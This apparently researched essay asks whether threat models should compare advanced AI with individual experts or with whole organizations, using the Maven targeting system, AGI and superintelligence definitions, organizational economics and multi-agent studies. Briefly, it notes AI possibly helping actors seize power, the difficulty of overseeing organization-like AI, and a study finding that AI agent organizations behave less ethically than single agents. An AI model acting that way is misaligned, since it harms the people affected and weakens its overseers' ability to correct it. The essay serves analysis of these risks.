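# Should threat models compare advanced AI with organizations or with individual people?

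## What does it mean to compare an AI with a person or with an organization?

Researchers, companies and governments usually describe an AI system's abilities by comparing it with people. An individual comparison measures the system against one person, who may be a median adult, a skilled professional or the best expert in a field. An organizational comparison measures it against a coordinated group of people, such as a firm, a government agency or a research field. Both kinds appear in forecasts of AI progress, economics and work on AI safety, and writers often don't say which one they mean.

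The choice matters for threat models, which are explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, with which abilities, by which route and against which defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes threat modelling as finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how people could exploit or misuse it, or how it could otherwise cause harm. The abilities are often the hardest part to specify, and people tend to describe them by analogy, such as "as good as a graduate student" or "as good as an intelligence service".

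### One targeting system, two yardsticks

The two comparisons can give very different results, as they do for the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and choose targets. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. Computer-vision models mark objects that look like military equipment. Human operators review the marks, pick targets and send strike requests up the chain of command.

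The Maven targeting system was less accurate than a single intelligence analyst at identifying objects. In tests it was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item on Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. Its success rate dropped further outside the deserts that dominated its training data. A threat model based on this comparison focuses on error. The harm is a strike on the wrong object because an operator trusted a bad label, and the defence is a trained analyst who checks the labels.

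The same software looks formidable when compared with a whole targeting organization. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began with the 2003 invasion. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. A threat model based on this comparison focuses on capacity. An armed force that could never have staffed a cell of 2,000 may be able to staff one of 20, and a force that already has 2,000 trained people could run many cells at once. The model also has to account for pace, because Army leaders hope that units will one day make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Divided among 20 people, that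 is 72 seconds per decision, which leaves an analyst little time to catch a bad label.

Both results can hold because recognising objects was not the main constraint. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend about 97% of their time getting hold of data and 3% analysing it. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen quote him in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They also quote the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who recalled people moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems. This is organizational difficulty, the part of a task's difficulty that comes from needing other people's information, approval or work. Maven removed much of it, but a test in which one analyst looks at one image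 contains almost none.

The figure of 20 against 2,000, however, describes 20 soldiers using software, not software alone. A careless comparison between AI and an organization credits the AI with everything the people around it produce. Some of the reduction in staff also probably came from ordinary data integration and workflow tools. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so readers cannot compare how often the two cells made mistakes.

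### Agents and AI organizations

People direct Maven at every step. Much of the current debate is about agents, which need less human direction. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to take actions over many steps towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. Agents that interact form a multi-agent system, whether they cooperate or compete.

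In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "AI organization" to mean a system of language models in which the agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. They built two kinds. In an AI consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a single proposal for a client. In an AI software team, a project-manager agent split a job into tickets, and coding agents did the work and approved or rejected one another's changes. This definition excludes a thousand copies of a model answering unrelated questions for unrelated customers, as well as a set of trading agents bidding against each other.

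Whether a group achieves more than its members would alone depends on two properties, which Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate in an economic model of firms. Competence is how well a single worker, human or AI, performs tasks in a given domain, such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well workers combine their efforts, which governs how output changes as a group grows. In the worked example that opens their paper, every worker has a coordination score, and output per worker peaks when the firm reaches a size of

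$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

where $\bar{y}_*$ is the average coordination score in the firm and $\phi$, which they set at 7/4, reflects the gains from dividing up the work. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of six workers. A score of 0.9 gives between 16 and 17. At a score of 1 or more there is no peak at all, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Competence does not appear in the formula. If every worker became twice as skilled, output would double at every size and the best size would stay where it was.

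Imas and colleagues concede that this formula is a little ad hoc, and they present their scenarios as consequences of assumptions rather than forecasts. The distinction still helps in interpreting other people's measurements. A benchmark that scores one agent at a time tests competence, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a hundred such agents would perform together.

### Measuring an AI against one person

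Most well-known measures of advanced AI compare it with individual people. They developed around the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) proposes a scale to replace this loose term. The scale rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

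| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Early rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
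| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

From level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, so a "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult on most tasks and may be far better at a few. They rate systems on potential rather than deployment, so a system that could do a job counts even if law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace.

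Every level of this scale compares the AI with individual people, including the top level, which the paper labels artificial superintelligence. A system could reach that level by outperforming every living person at every task and still do worse than a good team, because a team can combine more skills than any one member has.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets a fixed time t per task. A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia. A 1-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. For a 1-month AGI, the tasks include founding a startup, supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI would have to do more or less everything.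 The time limit applies only to the human experts. Ngo deliberately leaves open how many copies of the AI run and for how long, so the comparison can set many copies of an AI against one person. He chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for people and has been harder still for language models, since a long task takes them further from anything in their training.

A commenter on the post objected that an answer an expert gives in one second can rest on years of work. The physicist Edward Witten could answer a string theory question instantly by drawing on years of private thought, so the real human input is those years. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit what one expert happens to have studied make an unfair test, and that his framework already treats a month of original research as a one-month task. His reply works for his purposes, but the objection raises a problem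 for all comparisons with individuals, because a lone expert's performance also reflects the contributions of teachers, textbooks and colleagues.

The framework's second assumption is about organizations. Ngo ends the scale at about a year because, he argues, longer projects almost always break down into pieces that people can complete without the full picture. That is plausible when a project is easy to divide and put back together. But if combining the pieces is the hard part, a 1-year AGI could still be unable to run a ten-year programme.

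The time horizon is related to t-AGI but easier to measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Evaluators can estimate it from a limited set of tasks, and the AI needs to succeed on only half of them, rather than beat most experts at most things. Because the unit is one person's working time, the time horizon doesn't show whether a group could finish the task sooner, a question that comparisons with groups raise directly. Thirty working days can be one person's effort over six weeks or thirty people's effort in a day. The two are nearly interchangeable for a parallel task, which many workers can split up and do at the same time. For a serial task, in which each step must wait for the one before, hiring twenty-nine more people achieves very little.

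### Measuring an AI against a group

Ngo's post extends the idea of a t-AGI to groups by defining a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. This is a stricter standard, because a t-AGI only has to beat *most* experts, while even with n set to 1, a (t,n)-AGI has to beat the best person alive. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

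OpenAI's scale is much vaguer. In July 2024 the company showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) recounts. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at level 5, organizations. OpenAI's leaders told staff at the time that their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2. Level 5 is defined as AI that can do the work of an organization, but the definition doesn't specify how well, over what period, or whether the organization is more like a corner shop or the Pentagon. The order of the levels is also doubtful. Many bakeries and bus companies run well without inventing anything, so an AI might do the work of such a firm before it reached level 4, the level for AI that can aid invention. It is also unclear whether "organizations"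 refers to what AI would replace or to the form AI would take.

The most exact organizational yardstick comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, keep AGI as an individual standard, a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues, although that level refers to the median *skilled* adult, which is a harder test. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is then AI far above human level across nearly all domains, and they set its bar at large groups of experts. Spelled out, an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of

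- tens of thousands of well-coordinated people, each at expert level,
- who work for ten years on a single problem,
- with the technology, education and textbooks available in 2010.

The ASI must also do the work in about a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues liken the human side to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If 20,000 experts worked for ten years, they would do 200,000 person-years of work, which the ASI would have to surpass in about a year.

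Comparing ASI with groups is partly meant to avoid a counting problem. One ASI might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, so it is unclear whether the fair comparison is with one person or with a group. Requiring an ASI to outperform both removes the need to decide.

The definition includes a date because what people can do depends on their tools, so any standard relative to humans moves as the tools improve. In the extreme case, no AI could ever count as superhuman, because a group of people could match it on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 and the period at ten years, and they judge that a group with those limits could not build an ASI first.

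They also considered an alternative definition that needs no date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, since people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep contributing far into the superintelligent range. They also considered the name misleading. Even if humans could add no thinking to a powerful ASI, it would still take humans to use it to produce things that humans find useful and worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete.

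The definition of ASI is useful for thinking about the far future, but it has two drawbacks for a threat model. First, it idealises the human group. A footnote defines a "collective" as the best that a large and well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or through a team of the ideal size. Real companies and ministries fall short of this ideal because, as Imas and colleagues note, information degrades in handoffs and people have their own careers to think about. An AI could therefore outperform every existing organization and still not be an ASI. Second, the definition requires broad superiority. A system that surpassed a national cyber command at breaking into networks but was mediocre at everything else would not be an ASI, yet it would belong near the top of any list of threats.

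The range between AGI and ASI is therefore wide, covering any AI that is better than one ordinary person but worse than an ideal research field. Genewein and colleagues place a system with expert-level ability across the board in that range and decline to divide it further. The 2023 scale used "ASI" for a system that beats every individual, whereas the 2026 report uses it for one that beats large groups of experts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of both.

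### Three meanings of "organization"

When people say that AI will be "like an organization", they may mean any of three things.

In such a comparison, the person or organization may be the standard an AI must beat. DeepMind's definition of ASI sets this kind of standard. It doesn't specify the AI's internal structure, so either one enormous model or a million small ones could qualify.

People who compare AI with an organization may mean that the AI takes the form of one, as in the consultancy and the software team that Shen and colleagues built. An AI organization in this sense does not have to perform well. If its agents coordinate badly, it may do worse than a single agent or one competent person.

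They may instead mean the setting in which the AI works. Maven operates within an army, which supplies it with satellite feeds, weapons and legal authority that no software could obtain by itself. The army also has officers who can refuse a request. A setting often makes an AI more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others.

The AI's form, the setting it is used in, and the standard it is compared with can vary independently. When a criminal gang uses one agent to write fraudulent emails, the form is individual and the setting is organizational. The investigator chooses the standard, which could be a lone fraudster or a call centre full of them. Confusing the three leads to errors when evidence about one is used to draw conclusions about another. If a team of agents outperforms one agent, that is a finding about form, and it doesn't show whether the team could match a human firm.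 If 20 soldiers with Maven match 2,000 without it, that is a finding about AI in a particular setting, and it doesn't show that Maven alone can do the work of 1,980 people.

### What the choice should predict

Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, explains why the standard of comparison now has to be specific. When AI was far from human level, the various definitions of AGI pointed in roughly the same direction. AI's abilities have since risen unevenly, so it may meet some definitions long before others. Toner advises anyone who expects a sudden change in the world to name the milestone that would set it off and say why. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips.

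That advice implies that a comparison is useful if it helps predict something. Three predictions depend on whether we compare an AI with a person or with an organization, and the better comparison may differ from one prediction to another.

The choice of comparison affects predictions about economic displacement, meaning when and how AI takes over paid work. If displacement depends on individual ability, jobs should go gradually, as AI comes to match the people who hold them. If it depends on organizational ability, much of the change should come only once AI agents can coordinate. Imas and colleagues show in their model that the change could then be sudden, as firms made of AI outcompete firms made of people.

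The choice of comparison also matters for strategic danger, the chance that AI gives a state, a small group or the AI itself the means to do large-scale harm or take power. Comparing AI with a person directs attention to the brilliant specialist, for example one who could help a lone attacker past a technical obstacle. If the comparison is with an organization, the worry is a sustained campaign, which needs many skills at once along with supply, planning and secrecy. AI companies face the same choice when they set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

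The last is the difficulty of oversight, meaning of seeing what an AI is doing and correcting it. Someone who pictures the AI as a single talented employee will expect to manage it by reading its work and asking questions, while someone who pictures a corporation will expect that no single member knows everything it is doing and that its records are too long for any one person to read.

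## What can an organization do that its best member cannot?

The choice between the two comparisons matters only if organizations can do things that their best members can't. They often can. Aircraft makers regularly design airliners, which no engineer could do alone. But at chess, a company would play about as well as its strongest player. Economists and management theorists have long tried to explain where the advantage of groups comes from and why it doesn't keep growing as groups get bigger.

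### Where the advantage comes from

The oldest explanation for why organizations can do more than individuals is the division of labour. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory in which ten workers, each doing at most three of the steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith was certain that an untrained person working alone could not make 20 a day. Much of the gain in manual work comes from practice and from not switching between steps, while specialising in intellectual work mainly adds breadth. A rocket company can employ one person who has spent a career on engines and another who has spent one on guidance, but its expertise in engines is still limited to what its engine specialists know.

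People also know different things because they are in different places. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends heavily on local knowledge, such as which machine is standing idle, who has surplus stock and which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A central planner therefore has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". Prices let people coordinate without sharing everything they know. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why.

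Hayek was defending markets against central planning, but his argument also applies to large firms, which are centrally planned internally. A firm's staff collectively know far more than any one of them, but its head office, however clever, can use only the information that reaches it. An AI that outperformed every employee in an exam would still need access to the bookings to know which ship was half-empty. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market, so the obstacle is getting the information to one place. Maven's users partly overcame that obstacle by putting their data on one map.

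In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later work, Herbert Simon argued that people lack the attention, memory and time to weigh every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. An organization helps by dividing a decision that is too big for one person into smaller ones. A purchasing officer takes the budget and the product design as given and only has to choose a supplier. That makes the job manageable, though the officer may never notice that the design is a mistake. Some of the structure of human organizations therefore compensates for human limits, and an AI that could keep more in mind at once might need less of it.

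Luis Garicano (2000) explained hierarchies as a way to limit how much most workers have to learn. Front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to a few people who have learned to solve the rare ones. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why work inside an organization involves more than solving the problem at hand. Suppose that 100 clerks each meet 20 cases a day and can settle 95% of them. They pass the other 100 cases to five specialists, who also settle 95%, and the last five go to the head of the office. The office deals with 2,000 cases a day, but only its head has to learn how to handle the rarest. The system works only if the clerks can tell when a case is beyond them. An AI could settle as many cases as a clerk and still do the job badly if it guessed at the remaining 5% instead of passing them on.

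### What stops organizations from growing

Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. His answer, which Barres and colleagues also use, is that using markets has costs, such as finding a seller and negotiating a contract, so for some activities it is cheaper to have a manager direct the work. But managing has costs too, and they rise as managers have more to keep track of. A firm should therefore grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Coordination costs also set the best firm size in Imas and colleagues' model.

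Oliver Williamson added in 1967 that a hierarchy loses some control at every level. Suppose that each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended. If every manager has seven direct reports, an organization of 2,000 people needs five levels, so an instruction from the top is handed down four times. The bottom level then carries out only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the top intended. Reports sent upwards also lose accuracy at each level, so the people at the top may not find out what went wrong.

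Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, saw a related problem in software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding staff to a late project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more people to keep informed. In a group of n people, the number of pairs who may need to talk is

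$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A cell of 20 people, the size of the one that used Maven, contains 190 pairs. The 2,000-person cell in Iraq contained 1,999,000. Suppose every pair needs to talk for an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In a group of n people, each person spends n − 1 hours talking and has 41 − n hours left for other work. The group's total time for other work peaks at 420 hours, with 20 or 21 people, and falls to zero with 41. Real organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A strict hierarchy of 2,000 people needs only 1,999 reporting lines, but it suffers the losses that Williamson described.

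Some tasks would resist division even if talking cost nothing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about machines with many processors, and it applies equally to people. If a share p of the work is parallel and the rest is serial, n workers finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

When 90% of a task can be done in parallel, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than 10 times as fast, because adding workers doesn't shorten the 10% that must be done serially.

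Amdahl's law makes Google DeepMind's definition of ASI look less demanding. Suppose the human group is 20,000 experts with ten years to work on a problem. If even 1% of the work is serial, meaning that it can't be divided among them, they work only about 99.5 times as fast as one expert with all their skills. In ten years, they would achieve what that expert would in about 995 years. One AI with those skills, working alone at 1,000 times human speed, could do the same in about a year.

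### Go, chess and airliners

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used three examples to show how much the gain from organizing depends on the task. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have picked out its strongest player, but the other employees would have added little, and the company would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat an internet team called "the World", whose tens of thousands of members voted on each move. Boeing, by contrast, can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

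Thousands of people can work on an airliner at once because they can agree in advance how the wings, engines and software will fit together. A Go position doesn't divide up like that, because the value of a move in one corner may depend on the whole board and on every move that follows.

The chess game is the weakest of the three examples, because voting is only one way to combine people's judgement. A small team of grandmasters working closely together might have done better. The Go example depends on its date, because in 2016 the company DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol with its program AlphaGo. Its staff did this by building a tool, which is a task that a team can divide, not by learning to play better than Lee. Organizations can sometimes get round a serial task this way, so a comparison has to specify whether it allows them to. DeepMind's definition of ASI deals with this problem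 by limiting the human group to the technology of 2010.

Organizations also gain little in reaction time, because "speed does not parallelize" (Arbital). A call centre with 1,000 staff can take 1,000 calls at once, but each call lasts as long as it would with one person on duty. Large organizations are often slower to respond than individuals, since a decision has to wait for several people. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. He gives no data for this judgement, though it supports his wider argument that corporations are a poor guide to the danger from AI.

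### Choosing the best of many ideas

When a problem can't be divided, a group can still benefit from its size by giving the whole problem to every member and keeping the best answer. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of ten independent ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For scale, about one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The table compares this gain with the other two effects of size.

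| People (n) | Pairs who may need to talk | Speed-up when 90% of the work is parallel | Best of n ideas, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

When an organization grows from 10 people to 1,000, the speed-up and the advantage of the best idea each roughly double, while the number of pairs of people grows about 11,000-fold.

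Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated teams that choose their best idea, with each person's ideas having an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. He found that the best idea averaged about 125 for a team of 100 and about 135 for a team of 1,000. With a standard deviation of 20, those averages should be about 150 and 165, and his results fit a standard deviation of about 10. With either value, adding people brings the diminishing returns he describes.

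Miles thought even this model was too optimistic about companies, partly because people's ideas are similar. Colleagues often share training and assumptions. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, lower than the best of 100 independent ideas.

His other reason is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. Suppose a manager rates all the ideas, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality. The top-rated idea out of 1,000 will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge choosing from ten ideas would do almost as well. So a company with ten people and a mediocre judge would gain almost as much from finding a perfect judge as from hiring another 990 people.

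Miles's example is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, which a commentator first took for a mistake. If someone in a company of human players had suggested it, the others would almost certainly have rejected it. Good answers to some problems are much easier to recognise. For example, anyone can check whether a key opens a lock, but telling from the blueprints whether a rocket will explode takes much the same skills as designing one that won't.

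In research on group decisions, *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to show are right. Group members can work independently, or each can improve on the previous member's solution. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested both methods in simulations and experiments and found that the better one depends on the members' skill and the problem's complexity.

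### Collective intelligence

These calculations ignore how well people work together, which varies a great deal between groups. In intelligence testing, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in their scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, using two studies with 699 people.

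In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. One factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores on these tasks, and the next factor for only 18%. The groups then played checkers against a computer. A group's c correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the most intelligent member's score, and neither was statistically significant.

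The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, again found a single main factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It correlated slightly more strongly with their average skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (0.26). Groups scored lower when a few people dominated the conversation.

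Later work has weakened these findings. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found that c had a correlation of only 0.26 with performance on other tasks, half the figure from the checkers game. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced c in every attempt, but every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Individual intelligence had an even weaker correlation with performance, 0.06, but that estimate rested on five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had found an average of 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

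In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that includes Woolley, analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. How members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) objected that all 22 studies were by Riedl's team and that the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which conflict with its findings. In Rowe and colleagues' own experiment with 29 student groups, two factors fitted the results better than one.

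The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of students problems with one correct answer each. The members' individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective score, compared with 0.15 in the original studies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that coordination may matter more for open-ended tasks, such as negotiation, and in larger groups, but they tested neither.

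None of the results about c show that a group can beat its best member, because c is used to compare groups with one another. Blanchard and colleagues compared pairs with individuals. Pairs got 80% of a set of visual pattern puzzles right, against 69% for people working alone, and 70% of a set of trick arithmetic questions, against 48%. But the figures for individuals are averages of the two members, so a pair could have improved on them just by deferring to the better one. On the arithmetic questions, the pairs were also answering items that both members had just tried alone. In about a third of the pairs, collective scores were well above individual ones. These pairs divided speaking turns less equally than the weakest pairs did, as we would expect if the abler member took the lead.

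### Diversity and ability

If people with similar skills have similar ideas, some members of a team of top performers may add little. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported a computer experiment in which a random team beat a team of the best individuals. The "problem solvers" were simple search procedures looking for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each procedure checked three different distances ahead, from 1 to 20 places, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three distances led to one. Of the 6,840 (20 × 19 × 18) possible procedures, Hong and Page compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. The members of a team took turns, each starting from the highest point the team had reached.

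In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced the result with teams of nine and numbers from 1 to 12. On a scale from 1 to 100, the random teams averaged 94.82 and the teams of top performers 92.53, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The top performers in any run tended to have nearly the same three numbers in different orders, so they got stuck in the same places.

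Hong and Page also published a theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that it is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that all the procedures together always find the highest value, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that extra copies of the best one add nothing, so the full set must beat any number of copies of its best member. Thompson also reran the experiment with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible. They did worse than the typical random team, though they should have done better if diversity were the cause of the random teams' success. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from changed assumptions intended to make the comparison fair.

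Grim and colleagues found out when the result holds. In the original experiment, the 2,000 values were random, so a procedure that did well on one set owed its success more to luck than to expertise and was likely to do badly on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the values smoother, so that neighbouring points were similar, success carried over from one problem to another, and teams of top performers won. When they allowed a larger range of procedures, the random teams won again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a separate replication, concluded that the models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whom a firm should hire, though it does show how a team of similar experts can fail together.

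The assumption about copies is unrealistic for people. As Thompson points out, ten people painting a house would spread out, while ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall. The assumption is more realistic for AI, because a developer can easily run many copies of one model.

### When a group is the right standard

A threat model should require an AI to match a group when people can divide the task into parts that fit back together, as with an airliner, or when the task needs knowledge that only people in different places have. The same applies when extra attempts help and are easy to check. Searching for security flaws in software meets several of these conditions, because people can examine different programs at the same time and often confirm a flaw by trying it out. Even if we know that an AI is as good as one expert at this task, we know little about what thousands of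 copies could find in a week.

AI is better compared with the best individual when most of the work must be done in sequence, when quick reactions matter, or when good answers are hard to recognize. In these cases, an organization performs at about the level of its best member, or worse. An AI that beats the best person at such work will therefore probably beat most organizations at it too, even if it cannot coordinate with anyone.

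Most large projects combine work that many people can do in parallel with decisions that only a few people make. A drug company can test thousands of compounds at once, but it then has to wait for clinical trials, and a few people decide after each trial whether to continue. It makes sense to compare an AI with the whole company for testing compounds and with the best available judge for deciding whether to continue. An AI that outperformed the company's entire laboratory staff might still bring the drug to patients only slightly sooner, because the trials would take just as long.

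## Do teams of AI agents gain what human organizations gain?

Teams of AI agents do much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. A developer can copy an agent exactly and pass on everything in its working memory, which no employer can do with staff, so some limits on human organizations may not apply to AI. But AI teams have weaknesses of their own, and they have coordinated poorly in most experiments.

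### How AI staff differ from human staff

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of good managers and rare talent among the reasons firms become less efficient as they grow. Copying removes that scarcity for AI agents, because a developer can run as many copies of a good agent as it can pay for. It also eases one of the problems Brooks saw with adding people to late software projects, since a new copy has all the skills of the original and nobody has to stop work to train it. But someone still has to divide up the work again, and extra copies don't shorten a task whose steps must be done in order.

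AI teams could also lose less information in handovers. People mostly pass on summaries of what they know, but Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can hand over their complete working state, including codebases, half-finished derivations and everything in the context window (the text a model can take into account at once). In Williamson's hierarchy, an instruction that lost 10% of its content at each of four handovers arrived 66% intact. If the loss fell to 1% per handover, it would arrive 96% intact.

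But copying one agent's working state is easier than merging several. A new agent can inherit one colleague's full history, while an agent combining the work of ten colleagues must read ten histories, which may not fit in its context window. Agents therefore often send each other summaries, and they lose detail much as people do. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, adds that agents tend to treat these summaries as authoritative.

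Concern for their careers may also lead human staff to hide bad news or compete with colleagues. Copies of a model have no promotion to seek, and a developer can give them all the same objective, which weakens one source of division found in large firms. The agents may still fail to pursue what their user wanted, and Shen and colleagues found that AI organizations can behave less ethically than single agents.

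The main disadvantage of copies is that they share blind spots. If one copy overlooks the answer to a problem, the others probably will too, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. If the quality of any two copies' ideas had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 ideas would be only about one standard deviation above the mean, no better than the best of four independent ideas.

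Copies also can't make up for each other's weak skills. In Imas and colleagues' example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Their formula for competence gives more weight to the weaker skill, so each scores only 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. An AI agent that scores 1.7 alone still scores 1.7 in a team of its own copies, whatever the team's size. So an AI could match the average person and still do worse than a well-chosen group of average people. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by mixing different models or by giving agents different tools and information, but agents that have less in common also communicate less easily.

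### How agent teams go wrong

Much of the research on how agent teams fail builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). In an early version, expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 traces (step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did) from seven systems.

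Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure and put them in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of more than 200 traces, 42% of failures were problems with specifying the task and the agents' roles, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were poor checking of the results.

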